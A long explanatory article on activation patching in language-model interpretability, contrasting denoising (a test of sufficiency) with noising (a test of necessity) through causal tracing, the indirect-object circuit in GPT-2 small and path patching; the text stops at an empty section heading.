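# Testing Whether a Circuit in a Neural Network Is Necessary or Sufficient: Activation Patching in Both Directions

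## Circuits, clean runs and corrupted runs

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, saves the intermediate values from one run, and copies some of them into the other. If the output changes, the copied values carried information relevant to the behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the method mostly on language models, to support claims that a few components do a certain job. Such a claim may mean that the components are enough to produce the behaviour, or that the model cannot produce it without them. Copying values in one direction tests the first meaning, and copying them in the other direction tests the second. Published descriptions sometimes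 swap the two.

### Components and the stream they share

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running value of the vectors the residual stream. Two kinds of component read the stream, compute an output and add it back to the stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of neurons) process the information at each position. If x is the stream entering an attention layer and y is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads, the next component receives x + y. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every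 token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next.

An activation is any intermediate value in this process, such as the output of one head or the whole stream at a given layer and token position. Because components affect each other only by adding to the stream, an experimenter can replace one head's output with a different vector of the same length and let the rest of the computation continue.

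One can draw such a model as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used roughly this definition for the best-known circuit in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. This definition is weaker, since more than one subgraph can recover the performance. The paper's own results support this point. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models and found that circuits with clearly different edges carried out the same computation.

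### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues studied a circuit for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), can be solved with a simple procedure of finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

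Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Three groups of heads produce most of the behaviour. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and mark it as a repetition. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for the subject, John) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Another group, the Negative Name Mover Heads, makes the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about its purpose.

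Patching requires a second prompt on which the model does not answer "Mary". The simplest way to get one is to change who gives the drink, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. The two have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. They also share their grammar and both names. Parts of the model that register that the text is English, or that a name should come next, therefore do the same work on both prompts, and copying their activations across makes no difference. Patching can detect only the parts that handle which name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues instead used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and neither of the first two is a better answer than the other. The choice of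 corrupted prompt affects what a patching experiment can detect.

### The logit difference and the normalised score

To measure how strongly the model favours "Mary", researchers usually take the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for experiments of this kind, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35 on a close variant of the sentence. The difference is 2.74, so the model assigns "Mary" about fifteen times the probability of "John" (e^2.74 ≈ 15). Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

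The logit difference is more useful than the probability of "Mary" because it isolates the choice between the two names. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the difference.

Raw logit differences vary from task to task, so experimenters rescale them with the clean and corrupted runs as fixed points:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

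Each term is a logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". In the notebook, the average is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. These averages are symmetric because the eight prompts form four pairs, and each prompt serves as the corrupted version of its partner. If a patch in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −3.55 to 1.42, the score is (1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 4.97 / 7.10 = 0.70, which means the patch has recovered 70% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

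A score of 0 means the patched run looks like the corrupted one, and 1 means it looks like the clean one. A negative score means the patch made the answer worse than corruption alone did. A score above 1 means the patched model favours "Mary" more than the intact model does, which can happen when a patch restores the heads that support the answer but not the ones that oppose it.

With mirrored prompts like these, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit difference of zero. A patch can produce that score by removing the model's preference between the names without supplying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this kind of false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the individual logits as well.

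### Three runs and two directions

A patching experiment takes three runs of the model, in this order.

1. The clean run. The model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations and notes the logit difference.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter notes the logit difference and, if the next step needs them, saves these activations too.
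3. The patched run. The model processes one of the two prompts again, but at a chosen component the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one saved from the other prompt. Everything before that point is unchanged. Everything after it recomputes, so later components respond to the replacement.

The experimenter then repeats the third step for each component of interest. Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small this way takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

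The two directions of patching differ in which prompt the model processes in the third run. In denoising, or restoring, the model runs on the corrupted prompt and receives clean activations, and the experimenter looks for patches that restore the behaviour. For example, the experimenter can give one Name Mover Head the output it had on the clean prompt and check whether the model returns to "Mary". In noising, the model runs on the clean prompt and receives corrupted activations, and the experimenter looks for patches that break the behaviour. Giving the same head its output from the corrupted prompt tests whether the model stops answering "Mary". On the normalised scale, a denoising experiment starts at 0 and a useful patch raises the score, while a noising experiment starts at 1 and a damaging patch lowers it.

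Activations are sufficient for a behaviour if restoring their clean values in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. They are necessary if replacing them with corrupted values in a clean run removes the behaviour. Both are matters of degree, as the 0.70 above suggests, and depend on the chosen pair of prompts.

Neither notion implies the other. A component can be sufficient but not necessary, like a spare key when the first key still works, or necessary but not sufficient, like the battery in a torch. In either case the two tests disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contains a related theorem about a simplified model with a single block. In that model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of deleting it depends on how large its activation was. Without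 further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other. The theorem compares patching with deletion rather than denoising with noising, so it does not prove that the two tests can disagree.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than the finding that an activation merely matters, because it is striking when a single activation can reverse the whole output. That seems right, since far more interventions break a model than repair it. But a successful repair doesn't show that the intact model relies on that component. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a case study of this gap, in which a paper shows that changing some components changes the output, then presents those components as "the mechanism", although other pathways might have served equally well. On this account, necessity is a counterfactual claim about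 what the model would have produced on a specific input without the component, and it has no definite meaning until one specifies what stays fixed. In a neural network, the experimenter can do this by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed and stating what replaced it and which later components were free to respond.

### A common reversal

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run restores that activation, so it tests whether the component is sufficient. Descriptions of the method often mistakenly say that it tests whether the component is necessary.

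If the behaviour returns when the experimenter restores one clean activation in a corrupted run, that activation was enough to bring it back. Readers can mistake this for evidence that the activation is necessary, because the behaviour was missing without it. But the corrupted run lacks many clean activations, and restoring a different one might also have worked. To test whether a component is necessary, the experimenter has to start from a clean run and remove the component's clean value.

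The number of heads patched can also cause confusion. Patching a single head from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and so does patching twenty-six heads in the same way to see whether a proposed circuit restores the behaviour. The single-head experiment can seem to test something else because the circuit experiment looks more like a test of sufficiency. Testing necessity, for one head or a whole circuit, requires patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run.

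Even careful authors mix up the two directions. In the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a figure caption states that clean-into-corrupted patching reveals "necessary components" and corrupted-into-clean patching reveals sufficient ones, while the main text correctly states the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda, whose guide later papers cite for the distinction, twice write "denoising" in a passage on noising. To learn what a published experiment tested, a reader is better off checking which prompt the model was processing when the patch was applied than relying on the label.

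### Names for the technique

The labels vary because several research groups developed the method under different names.

| Name | Direction it usually means | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Either; some authors mean only clean into corrupted | Depends on the direction |
| Interchange intervention | Either | Depends on the direction |
| Causal tracing | Clean into corrupted | Sufficiency |
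| Resample ablation | Corrupted into clean | Necessity |

Of these, "activation patching" causes the most confusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define it as patching a run on the corrupted prompt, so for them it is always denoising, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use the term for both directions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating it as a synonym of "interchange intervention", and notes that some authors also use it for ablations, in which the replacement value need not come from another prompt.

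"Causal tracing" comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a study of how the larger model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the subject, rather than by using a second prompt. They then restored clean hidden states one at a time and let the later layers recompute. On 1,000 facts that the model could complete, the intact model gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. Restoring the single most effective state at the subject's last token brought the probability to 19.5% on average. This is a strong sufficiency result for a single vector. Because "causal tracing" has also been used for clean-into-corrupted patching in general, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name.

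"Resample ablation" is the clearest of the four terms, because the experimenter ablates, or removes, a component's contribution to a working run by substituting its value from another input. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find most of their circuit, works in the same direction. They ran the model on an ordinary IOI sentence, inserted a head's activation from the version with three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along chosen connections. In the terms of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this is resample ablation of single edges.

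## Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run: the test for sufficiency

Meng, Bau and colleagues ran the best-known denoising experiment, the causal tracing study in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is "Space Needle" and the object the model should supply is "Seattle".

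1. Run the model on the prompt. Save the hidden state, meaning the value of the residual stream, at every token and every layer. Record P(o), the probability of the correct object o.
2. Run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors with which they enter the first layer). The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. Record the probability of the correct object as P\*(o).
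3. Repeat the noisy run, and at one token and one layer overwrite the hidden state with the clean one. Record the probability as P\*ₕ(o), where h is the restored state.
4. Repeat step 3 for each token and layer, with ten draws of noise for every prompt.

Corrupting the prompt with noise can give a different verdict from swapping its words for others. Two differences then summarise the result:

TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

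IE = P\*ₕ(o) − P\*(o)

The total effect (TE) is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part of that damage undone by restoring one state. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. IE divided by TE is the normalised score defined earlier, with a probability in place of the logit difference.

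### Where the answer came back

Over the 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring clean states raised it again in two places. The first was the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. This is expected, because the model reads its prediction from the final state at that token, so restoring that state returns the clean answer by construction. The second, which was a new finding, was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring the state at layer 15 there raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, a normalised score of about 0.47.

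The 19.5% mentioned earlier for a single vector is a larger gain, of about 11 points, because it takes the best state separately for each fact. A maximum over many noisy measurements flatters the method, so the fixed-layer figure is the safer one. (The paper's numbers don't quite agree here. An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% around layer 15, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

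Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately to learn which were responsible. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers together, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

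A restored hidden state might help only because later MLP layers process it. To check this, the researchers recorded the MLP layers' outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state while holding those MLP layers to their recorded outputs, so the restored state could influence the answer only by other routes. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. When the researchers froze the attention layers in the same way, they saw no such difference between lower and higher layers.

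They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it to the residual stream, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Not every fact follows this pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi", and restoring a state at the last subject token, "Electric", does not help recover the answer.

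### What a successful restoration shows

The copied activation comes from the clean run, so it includes the effects of all the earlier components that fed into it, whether or not the experimenter restored them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer reads the two words together and raises the score of "Prize".

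Suppose the corrupted prompt is two random words. Restoring the neuron's output fully brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, and restoring only the embedding of "Peace" does nothing because "Nobel" is still missing. An experimenter who restores one component at a time therefore finds the neuron but misses the head and the embedding, even though the model needs both to produce "Prize".

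This is why Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as restoring a cross-section of the circuit. Restoring a set of activations brings the answer back if together they intercept every route from the changed words to the output. The invented circuit has three connections, from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Restoring the first and last is enough, because the head's signal to the neuron is then recomputed correctly. Restoring a different cross-section, the neuron's output alone, also works. So a list of activations that pass the test may contain several complete cross-sections of one mechanism, or only its last step.

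The result also depends on the later components, which read the restored value alongside everything the corruption left intact. In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" never received any noise. The state at layer 15 is sufficient for "Seattle" given those words and later layers that can carry the information to the end of the sentence. The restoration also doesn't reveal whether the state already holds the location or only a clean copy of the name, which later layers use to look up the location. Distinguishing these possibilities required the experiment with frozen MLP layers, which showed that the low layers hold something more like the name and the higher ones something more like the fact.

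### What a failed restoration does not show

A component that restores nothing may still be indispensable, as the head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit is. Its partner was corrupted, and one clean input out of two was not enough. (Such AND-like arrangements, and their OR-like opposites, explain much of the disagreement between the two directions of patching.)

A patch can also be too small to show an effect. If Meng and colleagues had restored MLP layers only one at a time, they would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that MLP layers play no part in recalling facts. When they restored windows of ten layers, they usually found one that brought the probability nearly back to its original value. The maximum averaged 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean run. Each layer probably adds too little to detect on its own.

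A third possibility is that the corruption changed too much. Heimersheim and Nanda advise keeping the difference between the prompts small when searching for components, since denoising tends to have low sensitivity. In their invented circuit, if the experimenter corrupts only the first word and leaves "Peace" in place, restoring the head's output alone is now enough to recover "Prize". The difference can also be too small, because patching cannot detect a component that does the same work on both prompts.

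### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. They applied it at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. The edits generalized best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the subject's last token, with a peak at layer 18, inside the region that tracing had identified. They took this as further confirmation that the facts are stored there.

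Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact instead of on averages. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters. For each fact, they restored the MLP layers around a given layer, measured the share of the lost probability this recovered, and then edited the fact at that layer. If tracing locates a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

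Some of this is a ceiling effect. The average edit scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably mattered little except at the last layer. But the ceiling also weakens the 2022 argument, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success in the middle layers is little evidence of where the fact was before. Hase and colleagues found the same result with GPT-2 XL and with other measures of success, including how well edits carried over to rephrased prompts.

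They then made editing as similar to tracing as they could. In a variant called Fact Forcing, the edit had to make the model give the correct object on a prompt with a noisy subject, the same input and goal as in the tracing experiment. Here the tracing effect helped predict editing success, but it explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question from editing, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which representations carry information about a fact during a run, and editing measures where a change can override that information, whatever the other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. This reading seems right. The editing experiments don't contradict the 2022 sufficiency result, that restoring one state recovers nearly half of the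 lost probability. But they no longer confirm it either, which removes much of the case for the stronger claim about storage.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the doubt to edits of internal representations. They adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at any chosen location. Edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit gives "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

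### Restoring an answer by a route the model does not use

Why should an edit work in a layer that does not hold the fact? Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave an explanation, and it came out of a problem with a finer kind of patching. Many researchers think that a model represents a feature as a direction in its activations, so they replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a the activation in the run under repair, and a′ the activation from the other run, then

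patched a = a + (a′·v − a·v) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises for the direction whose patch best produces the desired output.

A small network shows how this test can go wrong. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2, and 1. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no influence on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

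Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1, and we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two values equally. The patch adds 2 to each of them, so the hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This fully restores the clean output, even though the third value, the only one the network really uses, is still at its corrupted value of 1. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first value and changed the output through the dormant second value.

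Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for a direction in the eighth-layer MLP that encodes which of the two names comes first, and patched it between sentences that differ only in this order. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the MLP's entire activation increased the logit difference by 8%. Patching a direction in the residual stream at the same layer reduced it by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

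They also tested GPT-2 XL on 40 pairs of facts. For each pair they found a direction in an MLP layer such that patching it changed the answer from one fact's object to the other's, although patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They proved that every such patch has a corresponding rank-one edit to the layer's weights that produces the same MLP output at the patched token. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact was never stored, which would explain what Hase and colleagues saw.

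Causal tracing is less vulnerable to this problem because it restores whole activations. Restoring a whole activation from a real run sets the dormant part to a value it normally takes.

### The reply, and what has happened since

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds to the first version of the paper. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the paper's later conference version. The reply rejects the word "illusion" and makes three main objections.

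The first concerns the diagnostic. Makelov and colleagues become suspicious of a direction when its effect shrinks after they remove the part that later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the tiny network, using the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the third hidden value. With the ignored part removed, the patch yields 1.8 instead of 5, so the diagnostic would wrongly flag the one direction that is certainly right. The arithmetic is correct, but according to a footnote in the reply, the original code also rescales what remains of the direction to length 1. With that step, the patch yields 5 again, but so does the patch for every other direction that affects the output, including the misleading one. The tiny network is therefore too simple to settle whether the diagnostic works.

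The second objection is that the evidence from the indirect-object task is weak. The MLP direction cut the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Their own rerun gave flip rates of about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the two sides agree on the measurements. Makelov and colleagues could respond that a method misleads its users if it shows a large effect where there is nothing to find, and this would have happened to an experimenter who looked only at the logit difference.

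The third objection is the most damaging. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair and tested it on the same pair. A search with that much freedom can find a direction that forces one particular answer. They partly concede this in the conference version, where they note that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. In the full version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), they also grant that the misleading direction is in some sense a "necessity of linear algebra". The two sides still dispute whether to call it a fact about the network or an error about it. That difference matters for a claim of sufficiency. The patch is sufficient for the output in either case, but only a patch along a route the model normally uses supports a statement about how the model ordinarily works.

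*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that, with many methods, patched activations often leave the range of values that a model produces naturally. It also gives synthetic examples in which this change activates a hidden pathway and the result still confirms the experimenter's hypothesis. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly which patches relied on them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", when the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in single neurons, 81–100% of the successful patches found by DAS got most of their effect from those pathways.

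The problem was much less evident in the unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked for successful patches that depended on neurons going outside their normal range, and found that at most 0.8% did in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful patches on a subject–verb agreement task were candidates, but only after they barred the search from using the directions most likely to hold the genuine signal. These counts could be too low, because their detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. The evidence so far suggests a real danger for optimised searches, but there is little sign that it spoils ordinary patches in the smaller models.

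### Causal tracing in other models

The two sites that Meng and colleagues found have replicated fairly well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in four models, some of which generate text by filling in masked words rather than from left to right. In these models, MLP layers carry most of the effect at the subject's last token, and attention carries most of it at the answer position.

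The exact layer is less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through GPT-2 XL with three different wordings, and the strongest layer was 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. This small demonstration used only a handful of prompts, but it fits the broad band of layers in the 2022 averages, and the peak of a broad band isn't very meaningful.

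The relative importance of MLP and attention layers also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect, as before. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token also had a large effect. But when they restored a state and then returned the strongest attention layers to their corrupted outputs, this removed only 8% of the recovered effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 84% when they did the same to MLP layers.

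Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the severing method, since information can travel around a blocked attention layer. They then zeroed the attention updates, five layers at a time, and recall of the facts did drop substantially. They infer that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The cross-section point suggests another reading. Early attention at the last token of a name gathers the name's earlier tokens, so restoring its output may simply give the later layers a clean copy of the name, and zeroing it may deprive them of the name. On that reading the MLP layers still recall the facts, which would explain why severing them was so damaging in Qwen as well.

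## Putting corrupted activations into a clean run: the test for necessity

Choe and colleagues zeroed attention layers in working runs of Qwen models to test which layers the models needed. Noising is a more controlled version of this test because it replaces activations with values from a matched prompt instead of zeros.

### The procedure

To test one attention head on the indirect-object sentence:

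1. Run the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink, and save the head's output at every token.
2. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and replace the head's output with the saved one. Let everything after it recompute.
3. Convert the resulting logit difference to a normalised score, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Suppose the patch reduces the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.42. The normalised score is 0.70, as in the earlier denoising example, but here it means the patch removed 30% of the gap.

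The model may answer the "corrupted" prompt correctly. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma 2 2B using pairs of ordinary sums with different answers. The patch does damage because it inserts activations from the wrong sum. Sun wanted to score more than 79,000 connections on each of 64 kinds of sum, too many to do a separate patched run for each score. He therefore estimated each effect by multiplying the distance the patch would move an activation by the rate at which the model's error changes along the way.

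### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Step 2 overwrites an activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, which is called resample ablation. The experimenter can instead insert zeros (zero ablation) or the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation). The rest of the procedure is the same, but the three replacements remove different amounts of information.

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including any constant offset that later components rely on. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, and they used mean ablation for their knockouts. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the dataset, so a head that always outputs some name still outputs something name-like, but no particular name. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary indirect-object sentence repeats a name and an average over those would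 have kept the signal they wanted to remove. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Resampling from a matched prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts, and it puts specific wrong information in its place. That can make it harsher than zeroing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* contains a construction that shows this, and its smallest case has two components. The model answers "yes" if the sum of their outputs is positive and "no" if it is negative. On the clean prompt each outputs −½, so the sum is −1 and the answer is "no". On the other prompt each outputs +1. Now overwrite one component in the clean run:

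| Replacement | Value inserted | New sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −½ | −1 | no |
| Zero | 0 | −½ | no |
| Mean of the two prompts | +¼ | −¼ | no |
| Resample from the other prompt | +1 | +½ | yes |

An experimenter who zeroes the component would call it unnecessary, while one who resamples it would call it necessary. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this difference by measuring how far an ablation moves a component's signal, in units of the signal's difference between the two prompts. Resampling from the partner prompt is a dose of 1. In the table, zeroing is a dose of one third and mean ablation is one half. With real data, the doses of zero and mean ablation vary from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter does not set them.

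### Patching one connection at a time

Noising a head changes its output for every later component. If the answer gets worse, the experimenter cannot tell whether the head affected the output directly or through another head. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

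G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input reaches the output by four routes. Giving each route its own copy of the input makes them separate:

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To corrupt only what f₀ sends to f₁, the experimenter sets x₃ to the corrupted input and leaves the other copies clean. Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ multiplies by ten, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 10 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 33. Corrupting f₀'s output everywhere gives 11. Corrupting only the copy f₁ receives gives 13, and corrupting only f₀'s direct contribution to the final output gives 31. So 20 points of the 22-point drop pass through f₁.

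In a real transformer Wang and colleagues get the same effect with extra runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sending head its output from the other sentence, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. In that run, record what the receiving component would have taken as its input.
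4. Run the original sentence one last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through a third head. MLP layers still recompute, so a "direct" path in this method may run through MLPs. The receiver can be the final state of the stream, from which the model computes its logits, or one of a later head's three inputs: the query (what the head looks for), the key (what each earlier position offers for matching) or the value (what the head copies from matching positions).

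Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second arrangement.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an accepted account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting B after "A B … A". In the simplest account, the value that an induction head copies depends only on the token B itself. In a two-layer model, they corrupted every other route into that value input, all of which pass through first-layer heads. If the account were complete, the model's loss should not have changed, but it changed 36% as much as when they corrupted the induction heads' whole output. The figure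 fell to 14% when they kept the first-layer heads' input from B itself clean. So those first-layer heads do pass on information about B. Corrupting the whole induction heads would have shown only that the heads matter.

### First step in the indirect-object study

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. For each head in GPT-2 small, they patched the path from its output at the last token to the logits, and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

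Noising alone could not show what the heads do, so Wang and colleagues looked at where the first three attend. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the indirect object. They then passed names through each head's weights, and the name that went in was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Based on this evidence, they called the three Name Mover Heads. With the sign reversed, the two opposing heads score 98% on the same copying test, compared with 12% for an average head.

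The next step used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver and revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8 that control where the Name Movers attend. Repeating this process identified the rest of the circuit.

Freezing the other heads also keeps later heads from responding to the change, so each score reflects what the head itself contributes along that path. When Wang and colleagues instead knocked out all three Name Movers and let later heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

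### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit under both tests

Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit, in which a head passes "Nobel" to a neuron that also reads "Peace", gives different results under the two tests. With random words as the corrupted prompt, they are:

| Activation patched | Corrupted value into the clean run | Clean value into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | "Prize" lost | No effect |
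| Embedding of "Peace" | "Prize" lost | No effect |
| Output of the head | "Prize" lost | No effect |
| Output of the neuron | "Prize" lost | "Prize" restored |

In the middle column, corrupting any one component breaks the circuit. Corrupting the neuron's output removes the only thing that raises "Prize". The neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" to fire, so it does not fire if the head's output is corrupted and it reads a random word alongside "Peace". Corrupting the embedding of "Nobel" has the same effect one step earlier, because the head then copies a random word. If the embedding of "Peace" is corrupted, the neuron receives "Nobel" without "Peace" and again does not fire.

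The last column gives the denoising result from the previous section. Restoring one input leaves the neuron's other input wrong, so restoring the neuron's own output is the only single patch that works.

A similar asymmetry appears when the experimenter patches connections. Restoring two of them is enough to bring "Prize" back. In the noising direction, the experimenter can corrupt every connection except the three that make up the whole circuit, and the model still answers "Prize".

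Changing one word of the prompt at a time shows which component depends on which word. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", noising the head's output breaks the answer. If it replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel", so its output is the same in both runs and noising it has no effect. Noising the neuron's output breaks the answer in both cases.

### A layer with opposite verdicts

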